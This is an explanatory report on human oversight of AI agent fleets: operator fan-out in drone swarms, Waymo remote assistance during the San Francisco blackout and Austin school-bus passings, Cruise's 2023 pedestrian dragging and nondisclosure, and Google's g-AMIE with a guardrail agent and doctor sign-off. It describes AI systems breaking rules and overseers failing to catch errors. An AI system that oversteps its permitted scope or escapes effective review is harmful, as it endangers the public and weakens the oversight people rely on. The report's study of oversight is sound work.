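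Other experiments found different limits. In Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, people assigned goals to simulated robots in a search task. Performance levelled off at about eight robots, according to the summary in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), whose own experiments included tasks with no such plateau. In the search-and-rescue experiment of *Plan or not* (2014), the calculated fan-out was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. These figures mean that a robot took up about 43% of a person's time if it could plan and about 60% if it could not.

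*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) compared guiding simulated robots one at a time with guiding four at once. For 20 tasks, the maximum operator time fell from 100 minutes to 25. The robots succeeded slightly less often and waited an average of 15 seconds for the person. This may be worthwhile for an organization that pays its operators by the hour, depending on what a failed task costs.

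A fleet can also change size during a mission. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. When the number of drones changed by two or four from one clip to the next, accuracy showed no clear pattern. When the number rose by eight or more, people were less accurate than when it stayed the same. After a small reduction, they reported a higher workload than the new number alone would explain.

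The task tested attention rather than supervision, because software could detect a missing drone without a person. Hunt and colleagues say that the number of robots one operator can supervise depends too much on the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour for a universal limit to make sense. An operator who takes over a colleague's vehicles during an emergency would face the kind of sudden increase in number that lowered accuracy in their experiment.

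### The OFFSET field exercises

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried much larger numbers of vehicles in a programme called OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). Between 2018 and 2021, two teams built swarms of small drones and ground robots and tested them mainly at military training sites with streets and buildings. The last exercise took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the two people who took turns commanding one of the swarms and concluded that one person can supervise that many robots.

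The commander wore a virtual reality headset in a room with no view of the vehicles and saw the site as a three-dimensional model. The work went like this:

1. Before the mission, the team wrote a plan in phases and tested it in a simulator.
2. The commander loaded the plan and triggered each phase. The first phase usually sent drones to inspect the outsides of buildings.
3. A program called the dispatcher chose suitable vehicles for most tasks, and each vehicle planned its own route.
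4. The vehicles' cameras read printed tags that stood for bombs, enemies, medics and other objects. Some tags could disable a vehicle until a medic "revived" it.
5. The commander responded by ordering further tasks, such as searching a particular building, and by freeing vehicles that had blocked one another.

Nobody steered 100 vehicles individually. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

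The researchers measured workload with a microphone, a noise meter and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. Every five seconds, software combined the readings into a score from 0 to 100 and counted 60 or more as overload. An experimenter also asked the commanders to rate their own workload, stress and tiredness about every ten minutes.

Of 12,181 usable scores over 12 shifts, 377 (3.1%) showed overload, and these were heavily concentrated. On the day official visitors came to watch, overload reached 16.2% of scores in the first 35 minutes and then fell to 4.7%. The highest score came while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocked, and whether those flying home had finished their tasks or been disabled. The longest overload that day lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds and came during a similar count of which vehicles were still usable. Cummings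 and Mitchell had similarly found, with four aircraft, that knowing the state of the vehicles was harder than giving them orders.

The 3.1% is a rough estimate for several reasons. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model, even though the job depended heavily on sight. The noise meter failed much of the time. Stress appears to have inflated the estimates of physical effort, and the commanders generally rated their overall workload lower than the software did. The study also measured only how hard the commanders worked, not how many wrong orders they gave or threats they missed.

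### What failed

The next day, 17 November, there were strong gusts, and the mobile network linking the vehicles to the commander failed repeatedly. After each network restart, the team also had to restart every vehicle. The longest overload in the study, 4 minutes 15 seconds, came during these faults, when the team had switched to just 30 simulated vehicles. Because the network failures affected all the vehicles at once, those 30 were harder to supervise than 100 normally were.

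Later in that shift, the commander launched the plan again with real drones, but the display received no position data. Older drones began falling almost at once, probably because the wind had tilted them beyond their limits. Colleagues urged the commander to call the drones back, but the commander could not begin until about six minutes after the launch. The other commander said "We were flying blind" about a time when the team kept issuing orders even though the position data was at least half a minute old.

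The 103 different vehicles that the commander reached on the visitors' day included simulated ones, and they were not all active at once. The team had 91 real vehicles that day, launched 74 of them during the first 35 minutes, and added the simulated ones later. The largest shift had 140 real vehicles and 50 simulated ones, but both commanders worked on it together. Both had also helped to develop the system and used it for several hours every week, so a newly trained operator might manage far fewer vehicles. Adams told the Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research* that the work was a first step and not a final solution.

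The second OFFSET team, from Northrop Grumman, had one operator controlling 174 vehicles at once, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). A separate commander watched the mission and decided what to do next, and the operator turned those decisions into orders. An engineer monitored the vehicles' condition, a field officer ran operations on the ground, and eight or nine others handled logistics and safety. Including all these people, the team had about 14 vehicles per person.

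That swarm mostly did reconnaissance, because the ground robots could not find their position accurately enough to enter buildings. When navigation failed, the operator sometimes had no useful order to give and robots stood idle. All commands passed through one program, so if it had failed, the operator could not have commanded the swarm.

OFFSET showed that one person, with a support crew and a suitable task, can set more than 100 vehicles to work. It did not measure fan-out, because neither team repeated the same mission with different numbers of vehicles to see where performance levelled off.

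### Ways to raise the limit

Commanding vehicles as a group saves the most interaction time. At an earlier OFFSET exercise, reported in *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), a user marked areas of interest on a tablet and the robots divided the exploration among themselves. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people moved a flock by directing a helper robot that herded it. They rated their workload at 9.66 on a 21-point scale, compared with 11.87 when they steered the flock directly, but they still had to watch its shape and time their commands.

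An operator who commands vehicles as a group sees less of each one, which becomes a problem when one behaves oddly. At Fort Campbell, the dispatcher assigned tasks to both real and simulated drones. When people were standing in the launch area, a commander had to select the simulated drones one at a time, knowing that a mistake could endanger those people. The commander described feeling "red lined" when automatic selection was unreliable. Group commands need a reliable way to exclude individual vehicles, because otherwise the operator has to go back to controlling them one by one when the situation is most dangerous.

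*Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) therefore combined the two levels in one interface, where people could set a goal for the whole team or move a single robot. It tested the interface with 14 pairs of people, each pair with eight robots. The paper links poor performance by "out of the loop" operators to low engagement, poor awareness of the task and a lack of trust.

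Preparing plans in advance lets people think through a mission before any vehicles are flying. The commanders found the plans easy to run but could not properly amend them during a mission, so they had to respond to new information manually. One commander worried that triggering the wrong phase could have "very negative consequences". A plan reduces the operator's work as long as its assumptions hold, but after that the operator has to understand both the plan and what has changed.

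Agents that ask less often have a longer neglect time, which raises the fan-out. If each answer takes 30 seconds and a vehicle asks every ten minutes instead of every five, the basic formula gives 21 vehicles instead of 11. But an operator who hears from a vehicle half as often knows less about it and may need longer to understand each request. If answers then take a minute, the fan-out is back to 11. Cummings and Mitchell add that in an unfamiliar situation the operator may not understand enough to judge whether the automation is working.

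### Language models as the operator's interface

Several recent systems let operators give orders in ordinary language. *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) combined text, voice and direct control, and reported high user satisfaction in a preliminary evaluation. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) reported that missions took 64.2% less time and involved a lower workload than when people coded them by hand. Coding by hand is slow, so a good map-based interface would have been a harder test.

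*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious of these systems, built for emergencies such as a fire at a chemical plant. A language model proposes the steps for each task, and formal rules restrict the order of events. For example, robots must put out a fire before rescuing someone behind it. A separate program assigns the steps to robots, and the operator confirms or corrects the plan. With one operator and 40 simulated robots, the system completed 96% of tasks, compared with 76% for the best alternative.

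Chen and colleagues also report 77% fewer interventions and 49% less physiological stress. The operator still made 140 inputs in an 11-minute mission, or one every 4.7 seconds. Many of these inputs were to identify or verify things the robots had seen, which a person can do quickly. Even so, an operator probably could not keep up that pace for a full shift, or examine each plan carefully while doing so.

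Plain language lets an operator give orders faster, but it helps much less when the operator has not noticed that a vehicle needs one. This failure to notice was the main source of delay in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) uses a simple rule to predict how long a mission will take with one to five drones, so that an operator can decide how many to send. It tested the system in 255 simulated missions without human operators, so the benefit to them has not been tested.

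## Robotaxi fleets that call on remote staff

When a driverless taxi encounters something it cannot interpret, it sends a question to a person in an office, so the company does not rely on staff to notice that a car needs help. The person answers and then helps another car. Each car is an agent, and the cars form a multi-agent system because they share streets and staff. The evidence comes from routine use and from incidents on public roads. The companies supplied much of it, chiefly Waymo, the leading robotaxi operator in the United States.

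### What the remote staff do

Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) describes the procedure, which the company calls remote assistance:

1. The car's software does all the driving. In an ambiguous situation it sends a request, sometimes even when it could proceed alone.
2. Another program passes the request to a free member of staff who has the right certificate for that type of question.
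3. The person looks at images from the car, then answers the question or proposes a path around an obstacle.
4. The software checks the advice against what its sensors detect, and follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The person returns to the pool and waits for a request from any other car.

Waymo calls its remote staff "agents", but we use "remote assistants" to distinguish them from the cars. They answer questions the cars send and do not watch the traffic. The car resolves most of these questions itself before anyone answers.

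In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates over a video link. Tesla's staff can do this at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, but these delays matter less when the car is still driving itself. Waymo also has a tool that lets staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 they had used it only in training.

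Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) has the latest staffing figures. On 17 February, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Roughly half of the assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo's letter describes the average time from question to answer only as "a matter of seconds" and gives no figure for the slowest answers.

The ratio of one person to 43 cars includes some parked cars and is not a measured fan-out. Waymo was providing 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each assistant. If every ride produced one question, an assistant would have a little under two minutes to answer each one. All seven companies that Markey wrote to refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot do the staffing calculation that worked for the delivery robots.

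In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and found that its policies and practices followed the industry's guidelines. Waymo also scores its staff on speed and correctness but does not publish the scores, so outsiders cannot tell how much the assistants help.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation failure cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes they also request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. This works well for one broken light, but that evening many cars sent requests at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but that the requests created a backlog and added to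 the congestion.

Two later documents give the details: Waymo's January 2026 filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the taxi service, and *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also gives the views of the city's emergency services.

| Time | Waymo's account | The city's records |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Detects the first dark signals; no notable problems for several hours | |
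| 14:20 | | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 15:00 | Starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Around now, emergency dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal | |
| 17:14 | | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car blocks it and it arrives 40 minutes late |
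| 17:32 | | Firefighters set out for a fire; a Waymo car blocks one of the units |
| 17:55 | Suspends the taxi service | Staff call the hotline again about the blocked ambulance |
| 18:00–20:00 | | Reports of incidents peak |

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the CPUC's definition, a car could not proceed without help. The car drove on after more than 96% of these stops, so at most 64 required someone to fetch it. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. The city found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It says its staff were too busy to record every incident, and that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

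The cars mostly recognised the dark traffic lights correctly, but they made the mistake of waiting in the road for an answer. A ten-second wait is cautious, but after ten minutes the car is an obstruction. Neither document reports a wrong answer from a remote assistant. There were too many questions for the staff. If 70 people were on duty, as in February, and all 829 cars asked at once, each person would have had about 12 questions. At 30 seconds per question, the last car would have waited about six minutes.

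The backlog also hampered the emergency services. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One call took 53 minutes, most of it on hold, and the mayor eventually contacted the company directly. Waymo had been warned in June 2025, when dispatchers needed five calls during an emergency and the mayor had to send a text message. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

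Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. A legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that staff may have to free particular cars before others can move. That is hard when remote staff handle each car as a separate case.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a whole district as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes are sensible but specific to power cuts. An earthquake would prompt other kinds of requests, and a mobile network failure could prevent cars from reaching remote staff at all.

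### The school buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. From the start of the 2025–26 school year, the Austin school district reported Waymo cars driving past such buses. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry in October 2025. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars, which meant updating their software.

Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot fine anyone, described one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote assistant in Michigan answered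 "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

In this case, the remote assistant made the result worse. The car had stopped correctly, and it would probably have stayed there if the assistant had answered "Yes". However, School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates the NTSB's account, which is preliminary and leaves the probable cause open. The account does not explain why the assistant answered "No", and the software still drove past a bus with its stop arms out.

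The link between the car and the assistant was also weak. Every company told Markey's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. That is plausible when the assistant proposes a path, because the car can detect a cyclist in the way, but much less so when the assistant is answering a factual question that the car's software could not settle with confidence. If the car stayed stopped whenever either its software or the assistant judged that a bus might be loading, it would lose some time, but it would pass a loading bus only if both were mistaken.

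Markey's office asks whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection contributed. Neither the lack of a licence nor a slow connection is a likely explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, and the car had been standing long enough for four other vehicles to pass, so a delay of a fraction of a second should have made little difference.

The NTSB describes the remote staff's role only in this incident, so the others may have had different causes. The recall dealt with the cars' software, and Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that it did not fully solve the problem. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that a Waymo car passed another school bus on 25 March. Waymo's general policy is to decertify an assistant immediately after a mistake and retrain them. This may help the assistant,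 but it does not change the question the car sends or how the car responds to a wrong answer.

### Cruise's collision of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

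The engineering consultancy Exponent, which investigated for the company, found that the car had misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car therefore pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump because it clears the road, but here it meant dragging the woman 20 feet. Exponent concluded that a human driver would have done better.

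The car did not need the remote staff's permission to move, so they did not cause the dragging. Requiring a person's approval before a car moves after hitting a pedestrian would cause little disruption, because such collisions are rare and the car can usually stand still while the person looks at the images. In a later collision in Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a child at low speed and stopped almost immediately. The NTSB found that a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. But Waymo states in its letter that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without a person's confirmation. If so, a pedestrian's safety still depends on the car correctly identifying what it has hit.

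Cruise's management then made matters much worse. Cruise acknowledges that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, accused it of failing to disclose the dragging at a meeting the next morning. The company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. According to Luu's condensed version of the firm's report, Cruise's representatives knew about the dragging but did not mention it. They relied on a video to show what had happened, although a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that the law firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

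Cruise updated the software of 950 cars so that they would stay still after a collision of this kind. By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report, and $112,500 to the CPUC, all over what it had told the authorities. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of that year.

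### How often the cars crash

Waymo has a good safety record despite these incidents. Its cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, by the company's own comparison, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that cause an injury than human drivers, and 95% fewer that cause a serious injury or death. Waymo compares its cars' crashes per mile with an estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars prevented 841 injury crashes. Together these figures imply that its cars had about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

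The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Robotaxi companies must report even minor crashes, while human drivers fail to report about half of theirs, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, it was 4% higher, though Waymo's cars had driven few miles there.

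The researchers had to judge which crashes to keep, and they could calculate a rate only for Waymo because other companies do not publish their mileage. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that the software and vehicles keep changing, so older miles may be weak evidence about today's cars. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has mapped in advance. These limitations cast doubt on the exact percentages, but not on the finding that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do on the streets where Waymo operates.

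A crash rate does not show how the fleet behaves in a common-cause event, partly because it counts only crashes. It leaves out a car that delays an ambulance by 40 minutes, or one that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone.

The other reason is that a few bad hours barely change the average. Suppose all 829 cars in the San Francisco blackout had driven at 10 mph for the full 11 hours. They would have covered about 91,000 miles, or 0.03% of Waymo's total. If they had caused injury crashes at 100 times their usual rate, Waymo's published overall reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to about 81.4%.

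Cars that share software can also make the same mistake together. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A fault in one human driver is not automatically present in 3,000 others, although human drivers do follow one another into trouble, as they did past the bus in Austin. A regulator judging a fleet's behaviour in an emergency would need to know the longest waits as well as the average, how many cars were stuck at once and how quickly the company cleared them.

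### What regulators now require

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV was responding to the Burlingame incident and to another in which a Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt in either incident. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year. The DMV will lift the ban when the company shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

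The power cut had milder consequences. State regulators opened an inquiry, and Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Neither the company nor the city reports a fine. The Austin case has so far led to a recall and two federal investigations. The sanctions in all these cases fell on companies and executives, whereas a court convicted the test driver after the fatal Uber crash of 2018.

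California tightened its rules in April 2026. Since 1 July, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Companies must also report immobilised cars, collisions and certain system failures. Local officials can keep the cars out of an area during an emergency, according to Rodriguez's *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). The state also sets training requirements for remote staff.

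These rules deal with some of what went wrong in San Francisco, but there are no federal standards for remote assistance. Missy Cummings, who helped develop the fan-out formula that includes waiting time, told Insurance Journal that the power cut showed the need to regulate remote assistance (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). A useful rule would limit how long a car may block a road while it waits for remote help. Companies could then choose to hire more staff or build cars that request help less often.

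San Francisco wants the CPUC to go further and require joint exercises with the city and emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet. It has also asked for the time and place of every long stop, which Waymo treats as confidential. Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules. The city's request is reasonable because its ambulances and fire engines have to get past the cars.

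## Google's g-AMIE: AI agents interview the patient, a doctor signs off

Google's research system g-AMIE can interview patients when no doctor is free and queue their cases for later review. Its agents question the patient by text chat and draft a diagnosis and a treatment plan, which the patient sees only after a doctor has approved them. The wait is often acceptable for a patient with stomach pain, whereas a robotaxi that stops to ask a question may block the road until somebody answers.

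The evidence on g-AMIE comes from a 2025 simulation with actors. A study published in 2026 tested a related system on 100 real patients. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded both studies. The simulation is especially useful because independent doctors rated the agents' work before and after the overseeing doctor edited it. The edits worsened the diagnoses more often than they improved them.

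### Three agents and an approval gate

AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a system based on a large language model that Google developed for diagnostic conversations. In earlier simulations it told patients directly what might be wrong with them. In real clinics, only licensed professionals may do that. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, therefore describe a version with guardrails, which is what the "g" stands for. It may collect information but may not give individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. A case passes through the system like this:

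1. The dialogue agent interviews the patient in three phases. It first collects symptoms, medical history and medicines. Once it has a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions that help to tell them apart. Finally, it summarises what the patient has said, asks for corrections and invites questions.
2. The guardrail agent reads each reply before the patient does. If it finds individual advice, it revises the reply, with a limit of three attempts so that the patient does not wait too long.
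3. The note agent turns the conversation into a SOAP note, a standard medical format. SOAP stands for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan. The agent writes the sections in that order and then drafts a message to the patient.
4. A doctor reads the transcript, the note and the draft message on one screen. The doctor can edit the note and the message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

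The dialogue agent also has its own instruction not to give advice. Vedadi and colleagues considered this too weak on its own, because worried patients press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may supply one. They tested the guardrail agent on conversations labelled by three medical students, and it matched the labels for about 96% of replies. The students had agreed with one another only 80% of the time, so information and advice are not always easy to tell apart.

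The guardrail agent checks only for advice, not whether the dialogue agent asked the right questions or the note agent recorded the answers correctly. The doctor, who was not present at the interview, has to check both.

Vedadi and colleagues call this arrangement asynchronous oversight, meaning that the doctor signs off after the interview. With other medical chatbots, such as Mo from the telehealth company Alan, a doctor supervises the conversation as it happens. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation. The doctor can correct a misleading reply while the patient is still there, but has to be available whenever patients want to chat. Delayed sign-off removes that constraint because no doctor supervises the interview.

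### One case from start to finish

Amy Zhang, a fictional 47-year-old, has burning stomach pain that gets worse after meals. The correct diagnosis in her scenario is a peptic ulcer. In the chat, the actor playing her told the dialogue agent that she took ibuprofen for headaches and occasionally took omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, for heartburn. The agent asked about her weight, diet and family history, then how she used the omeprazole. It summarised her answers and asked whether it had missed anything.

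The patient replied that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which is a sign of bleeding in the stomach or nearby. She asked whether it could be something serious like cancer. The agent said that it could not discuss specific possibilities, and that she would receive instructions by email after a doctor had reviewed her case.

The note listed a peptic ulcer as the most likely diagnosis and stomach cancer as a less likely one. The proposed plan was an urgent endoscopy (an examination of the stomach with a camera), an acid-reducing drug twice a day and a referral to a specialist. The overseeing doctor approved the message after adding a warning that she should go straight to hospital if the vomiting returned or she noticed blood or severe pain.

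This edit was valuable, but it also shows a weakness of delayed sign-off. The agent had ended the chat without telling a woman who might be bleeding internally what to do if she got worse, and she would have found out only when the doctor reached her case. A clinic using this system would need a deadline for reviews and a way to move urgent cases to the front of the queue. It should probably also let the agent tell some patients to seek emergency care at once, even though that counts as advice.

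Vedadi and colleagues point out that the doctor also approved a plan that did not name the acid-reducing drug or give a dose. Its list of things to avoid included spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol, but not ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers. When a human clinician interviewed the same character, the plan specified 40 milligrams of omeprazole a day and included advice to avoid ibuprofen-type painkillers. An omission like this is easy to miss in a long note that otherwise reads well.

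### The simulation

Vedadi and colleagues used a medical school examination format in which trained actors play patients from a script. Half of the 60 scenarios involved conditions that physician assistants are expected to handle independently under British guidance, and the other half involved conditions outside that group.

Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 doctors in their first years of independent practice, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients in the United States, often under a doctor's supervision. The clinicians worked under the same ban on advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same kind of note. Another 20 doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, were told to review the cases as if they were responsible for the patient. Then 19 independent doctors rated the results.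 Neither group was told who had conducted the interviews, but g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians', so some reviewers may have guessed.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Important warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
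| Message sent, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

Raters found that g-AMIE definitely gave advice in none of its interviews, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 5% of theirs, and the doctors in 15%. One doctor told a pregnant patient with epilepsy to have a blood test so that her dose could be adjusted, which is ordinary good practice but broke the experiment's rules. One rater judged each interview for advice, and many cases were borderline, such as when g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful.

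g-AMIE is built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and so is the program that judged whether the leading diagnosis was correct. This shared model is a reason to distrust the exact percentages. The ranking is more reliable, because the independent doctors also rated g-AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses more highly than the clinicians'.

Treatment plans were much weaker than diagnoses in all three groups. By the program's count, g-AMIE's plans covered 38.5% of the steps in the answer key, compared with 32.9% to 34.1% for the clinicians' plans. An overseeing doctor therefore had more to contribute to the plan than to the diagnosis.

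The results do not show that g-AMIE is better than clinicians in ordinary practice. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, warn that the experiment probably underestimates the clinicians significantly. Doctors learn to link each question to a possible diagnosis and discuss that diagnosis with the patient, but in the experiment they were not allowed to share it. The clinicians also had to type instead of talk, could not examine patients and had no training in the procedure. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants had more years of experience than the early-career doctors, so the experiment is weak evidence about which profession is better.

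### How much time the doctor saves

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation by a doctor. This comparison is rough because the consultation time comes from an earlier AMIE study with other doctors. It also leaves out the time for consultations that reviewers asked for. Reviewers declined to send the message in 6.7% of g-AMIE cases, and if each of these cases led to a full consultation, the time saved would fall to about 33%. Doctors probably also talk faster than they type, so the time saved over a spoken appointment could be even smaller.

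The overseeing doctors took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. Vedadi and colleagues interviewed seven of these doctors, who preferred working with g-AMIE but found editing mentally demanding, as they were trying to write for the patient, other clinicians and billing at the same time. They asked for bullet points instead of large blocks of text.

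### Why the doctors' edits did not improve the diagnoses

The overseeing doctor's edits improved the rated quality of the diagnosis in 4 of 60 g-AMIE cases, reduced it in 13 and left it unchanged in 43. Edits improved the diagnosis more often when a clinician had written the note, in 10 cases for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and in 12 for the early-career doctors.

If edits were equally likely to help or to harm, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. This is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse, especially with a single rating per case. It is safer to conclude only that they did not improve the diagnoses overall.

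Across all the groups, the overseeing doctors reported a clinically significant reason for editing about 40% of the sections. The independent raters disagreed with many of their decisions, and judged that the doctor had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE cases.

One reason is that g-AMIE left fewer mistakes to correct, like the improved agents in the insurance example. Vedadi and colleagues also mention regression towards the mean. A note rated unusually high the first time will tend to be rated lower the second time, even if its quality has not changed. Both effects would make edits look less useful for g-AMIE than for the clinicians.

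Many edits made the notes shorter. Overseeing doctors often deleted g-AMIE's reasons for its list of diagnoses, for example, and raters may give a list a lower rating when it comes without reasons. If so, some of the lower ratings reflect worse documentation rather than a worse diagnosis. But edits also tended to lower the ratings of the tests g-AMIE had recommended, and a missing test can matter a great deal to the patient.

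The doctors and the raters may also have been working to different standards. The raters had an answer key, while the overseeing doctors were not told which clinic they were supposed to be in, what tests it offered or how quickly it could see the patient. The doctors could not ask the patient questions and could only send the message or request a follow-up. Several wanted to phone the patient, order a test or call an ambulance. The doctors had received general instructions but no training in reviewing an AI's notes.

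It is also possible that g-AMIE was better than the overseeing doctors at diagnosing these scenarios from a transcript. The experiment cannot settle this because it measured the agents alone and together with the overseers, but had no group of experienced doctors who handled the cases from start to finish on their own.

There are still reasons to keep the doctor. According to Vedadi and colleagues, the overseeing doctors consistently corrected invented or misremembered facts. In one note, g-AMIE had left out a pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore judged an inflamed gallbladder to be less likely. The doctors' edits also improved the follow-up recommendations. Diagnostic ratings do not count a warning like the one to Amy Zhang. The findings suggest asking the reviewer to concentrate on facts, omissions and emergencies. A doctor who wants to replace the leading diagnosis could first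 speak to the patient or ask a colleague.

Doctors and AI can improve on each other's work in other arrangements. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which general cardiologists handled difficult heart cases with help from AMIE. The quality of their decisions rose in 64% of cases and fell in 3%. This experiment tested whether AMIE improved the doctors' work, whereas the g-AMIE simulation measured what doctors added to the agents' work. The same doctors could produce both results if AMIE is better than they are at these tasks.

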